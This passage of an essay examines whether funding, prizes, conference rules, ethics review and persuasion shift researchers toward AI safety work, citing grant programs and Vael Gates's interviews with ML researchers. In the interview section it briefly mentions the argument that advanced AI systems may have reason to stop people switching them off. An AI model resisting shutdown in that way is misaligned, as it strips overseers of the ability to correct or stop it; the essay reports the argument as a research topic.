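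The scientists had more hits and more failures, as we would expect if they took bigger risks, and their change in topics suggests new work. But the foundation also gave them prestige and generous funding, so we can't tell from the results how much of the effect came from the length of the grant. The foundation may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something bold.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of American academics how hypothetical grants would affect their research strategies. They varied the amount and duration of the grants at random to separate the two effects. Longer grants made respondents more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer grants and larger grants both made respondents less concerned with speed, which suggests that scientists race partly to secure resources.

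These effects were small, and respondents would give up very little money for more time. Myers and Tham concluded that the design of a grant probably matters more for who applies than for what the winners do. Their result and Azoulay's are compatible if long grants attract adventurous people without making cautious people adventurous. Researchers may also react less strongly to imaginary grants than to real ones.

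A longer grant to a machine learning professor would not give her doctoral students more time before they apply for jobs. A funder who wanted the students to do risky work would also have to address their job prospects.

### Safety grants and prizes

Academics had several new sources of money for AI safety research in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. It listed 21 research areas and accepted a short first application, so researchers new to the subject could find out with little effort whether their ideas fit. The same month, Schmidt Sciences, also a philanthropy, announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety, an average of about $370,000 each.

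The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, opened a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with contributions from companies including OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications.

The number of applications shows that many people were willing to propose safety research for money, but not how many would have done the same research anyway. If getting machine learning researchers to change topic costs as much as Myers estimated for biomedical scientists, $40 million would shift the topics of only about ten people by 30 percent. A grant of $370,000 is less than a tenth of the estimated cost per person. Unless changing topic is far cheaper in machine learning, grants of this size will mostly attract researchers whose work is already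 close to safety.

Such grants could still be useful. A professor who already works on attacks on image programs might hire a student to try similar attacks on language models, and the student could spend a career on the subject. Myers's method would record a small change for the professor and miss the student, who had no earlier papers to compare against.

Prizes pay for results, so researchers have to find other money to do the work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, ran a competition called SafeBench that offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks, with entries due in February 2025. Good benchmarks could also attract people who like measurable progress but don't care about the prize. But a researcher could win with a benchmark she had already planned to publish at a conference.

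Nobody seems to have compared what winners and losers of these grants went on to study, and many of the projects are unfinished. The Alignment Project would suit such a comparison because it turned down more than 700 applications. If many of the strongest losing applicants carried out their proposed projects with other money, the grants produced less new work than they appeared to. If those applicants dropped their projects and the winners completed theirs, the grants did produce new work. There is no good evidence yet that this money produced either new or relabelled work. Ren and colleagues' suspicion that researchers relabel projects to win safety grants is also untested.

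### Impact statements and ethics review

Conferences and universities can also attach conditions to things researchers want, such as an accepted paper. In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a broader impact statement on the work's ethical aspects and possible effects on society. The rule gave researchers who cared mainly about publishing a reason to consider these issues too.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of broader impact statements. They sorted them by how authors described consequences, which parts of life those consequences affected, and what authors recommended doing about the harmful ones. Authors wrote about subjects including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and varied widely in how specific and certain they were. For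 example, one author might describe a particular group of people a system could harm, while another might say only that the method could have good or bad uses.

The requirement produced text that authors would not otherwise have written. Birhane and colleagues had found almost no discussion of harm in influential papers from before 2020. But authors wrote the statement after finishing their experiments, too late to affect their choice of project. They also had little reason to fear rejection for a bad statement, since the organisers reported rejecting four papers on ethical grounds out of more than 9,000 submissions.

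In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, in which authors say whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society and answer many other questions about data, code and experiments. Some authors may have started to think about harm earlier in their next project because they expected the question, but nobody has shown that they did. There is therefore evidence that researchers changed how they describe their work, but not that they changed what they study.

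Before starting a project, researchers who applied for money from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI had to describe the main risks the project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines read these statements and could ask for changes or further discussion. The institute released the money only when this review was complete.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who organised the review, described its first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). They reviewed 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered a survey afterwards, 58 percent said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

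This is better evidence of changed work than the NeurIPS statements, because the researchers could still alter their plans. But they were reporting on themselves to colleagues at their own university, and a change in design may be small. For example, a team might keep its topic and add a test of whether its program works equally well for men and women. The review could make a project safer without leading anyone to study safety.

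### Badges, tracks and awards

In January 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began to recognize authors who made their data public by printing a small badge on their papers. In *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, Mallory Kidwell and colleagues (2016) found that the share of the journal's papers reporting open data rose from under 3 percent before the change to 39 percent in the first half of 2015. The rate stayed low at four comparable journals without badges. Among authors who promised data, those who earned a badge were also more likely to have posted files that people could find and use.

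The badge may not have caused all of the increase in data sharing. The journal had a new editor who introduced other reforms at the same time, and authors who already believed in open data may have started sending their papers there. A small randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open* later found that offering a badge made no noticeable difference to data sharing. Even if the badge did work at *Psychological Science*, it only led authors to share data they had already collected. Posting a file takes a few hours or days, while switching to a new topic can take years, so the result is little evidence of whether a badge for safety would change what anyone studies.

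A new conference track offers a bigger reward, because its papers count when researchers apply for jobs. In 2021 NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, where reviewers were supposed to judge this work by criteria suited to it. Submissions to the track rose roughly fourfold, from 484 that year to 1,995 in 2025, while submissions to the main track rose about 2.4 times. This fits the idea that researchers do more of a kind of work once they can get credit for it.

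Researchers also needed many new tests for language models in those years, so the number of benchmark papers would probably have grown without the track. Some authors presumably sent it papers they would otherwise have sent to the main conference. Nobody has worked out how much of the growth was work that the track prompted. The same problem will arise with the special track on AI alignment introduced by AAAI, another large AI conference, because an author can move a paper there by changing its framing.

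The evidence that awards affect which topics grow is stronger. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi, 2021) covered more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. It compared each topic whose researchers had won a prize with others that had been growing in much the same way. Over the five to ten years after the prize, the winning topics produced 40 percent more papers than the matched ones and attracted 37 percent more newcomers.

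Differences in funding didn't explain the growth, which was greater when the prize came with money or honoured recent research. The arrival of newcomers suggests that people changed what they studied, although some may have attached a fashionable name to related work. Prize committees may also recognise a promising topic before its growth shows up in the number of papers, and matching can't correct for that.

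Who already gets the credit in a field also affects whether newcomers enter it. Myers reviews a study by Azoulay and colleagues, which found that after prominent life scientists died young, researchers from neighbouring fields moved into those scientists' subjects, apparently because they faced less competition or fewer gatekeepers. A safety prize that always went to the same few laboratories might therefore put off the outsiders it was meant to attract.

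### Changing minds and changing work

Persuasion appeals to researchers' wish to benefit society and requires no change in rewards. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before and found the other five through recommendations. The interviews covered the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the argument that such systems will have reason to stop people from switching them off.

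The researchers were split on both arguments. Those who disagreed often said that people would test systems before using them, that designers would avoid goals with dangerous side effects, or that someone would solve these problems in the normal course of development.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed the participants to ask whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs or led them to take any new actions in their work. According to Gates's analysis, *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 82 of the 86 people contacted replied. Fifty-one percent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15 percent, about a dozen people, reported a new action.

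Both were yes-or-no questions. A lasting effect could mean that someone had become more sceptical, and a new action could be anything from reading a paper to starting a project. Participants may also have answered yes to please someone who had spent an hour talking with them. There was no comparison group to rule out other causes, but the release of ChatGPT can't have been one because it came after the follow-up ended. Even if every answer was accurate, changed beliefs were more than three times as common as changed work, and nobody checked whether the dozen people who reported a new action went on to publish on safety.

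For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Collin Burns then had about 28 authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rate several essays and a talk introducing AI safety. They scored each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces written for a machine learning audience. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, came first, and a long philosophical report by Joe Carlsmith came last. Many of the researchers disliked speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted evidence from experiments.

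These ratings measure approval rather than persuasion. Steinhardt's posts are mostly about how AI systems change as they grow, and contain little about human extinction. Commenters on the results pointed out that researchers may have liked the posts because there was less in them to disagree with. One guessed that a typical researcher would read them and continue her career as before. Others suspected that the authors' standing in the field affected the scores. To test this, Gates and Burns would have had to give the same text to different readers under different names.

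The interviews also suggest why persuasion alone seldom changes what people work on. Gates discussed interest in working on alignment with 55 researchers, of whom 13 were potentially interested. That share is probably too high, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often said that they had other skills and priorities, or that they weren't the right people to solve the problem. A researcher could therefore be convinced that alignment mattered but continue with her old project, because she lacked a problem she knew how to start on or the money to hire a student for it.
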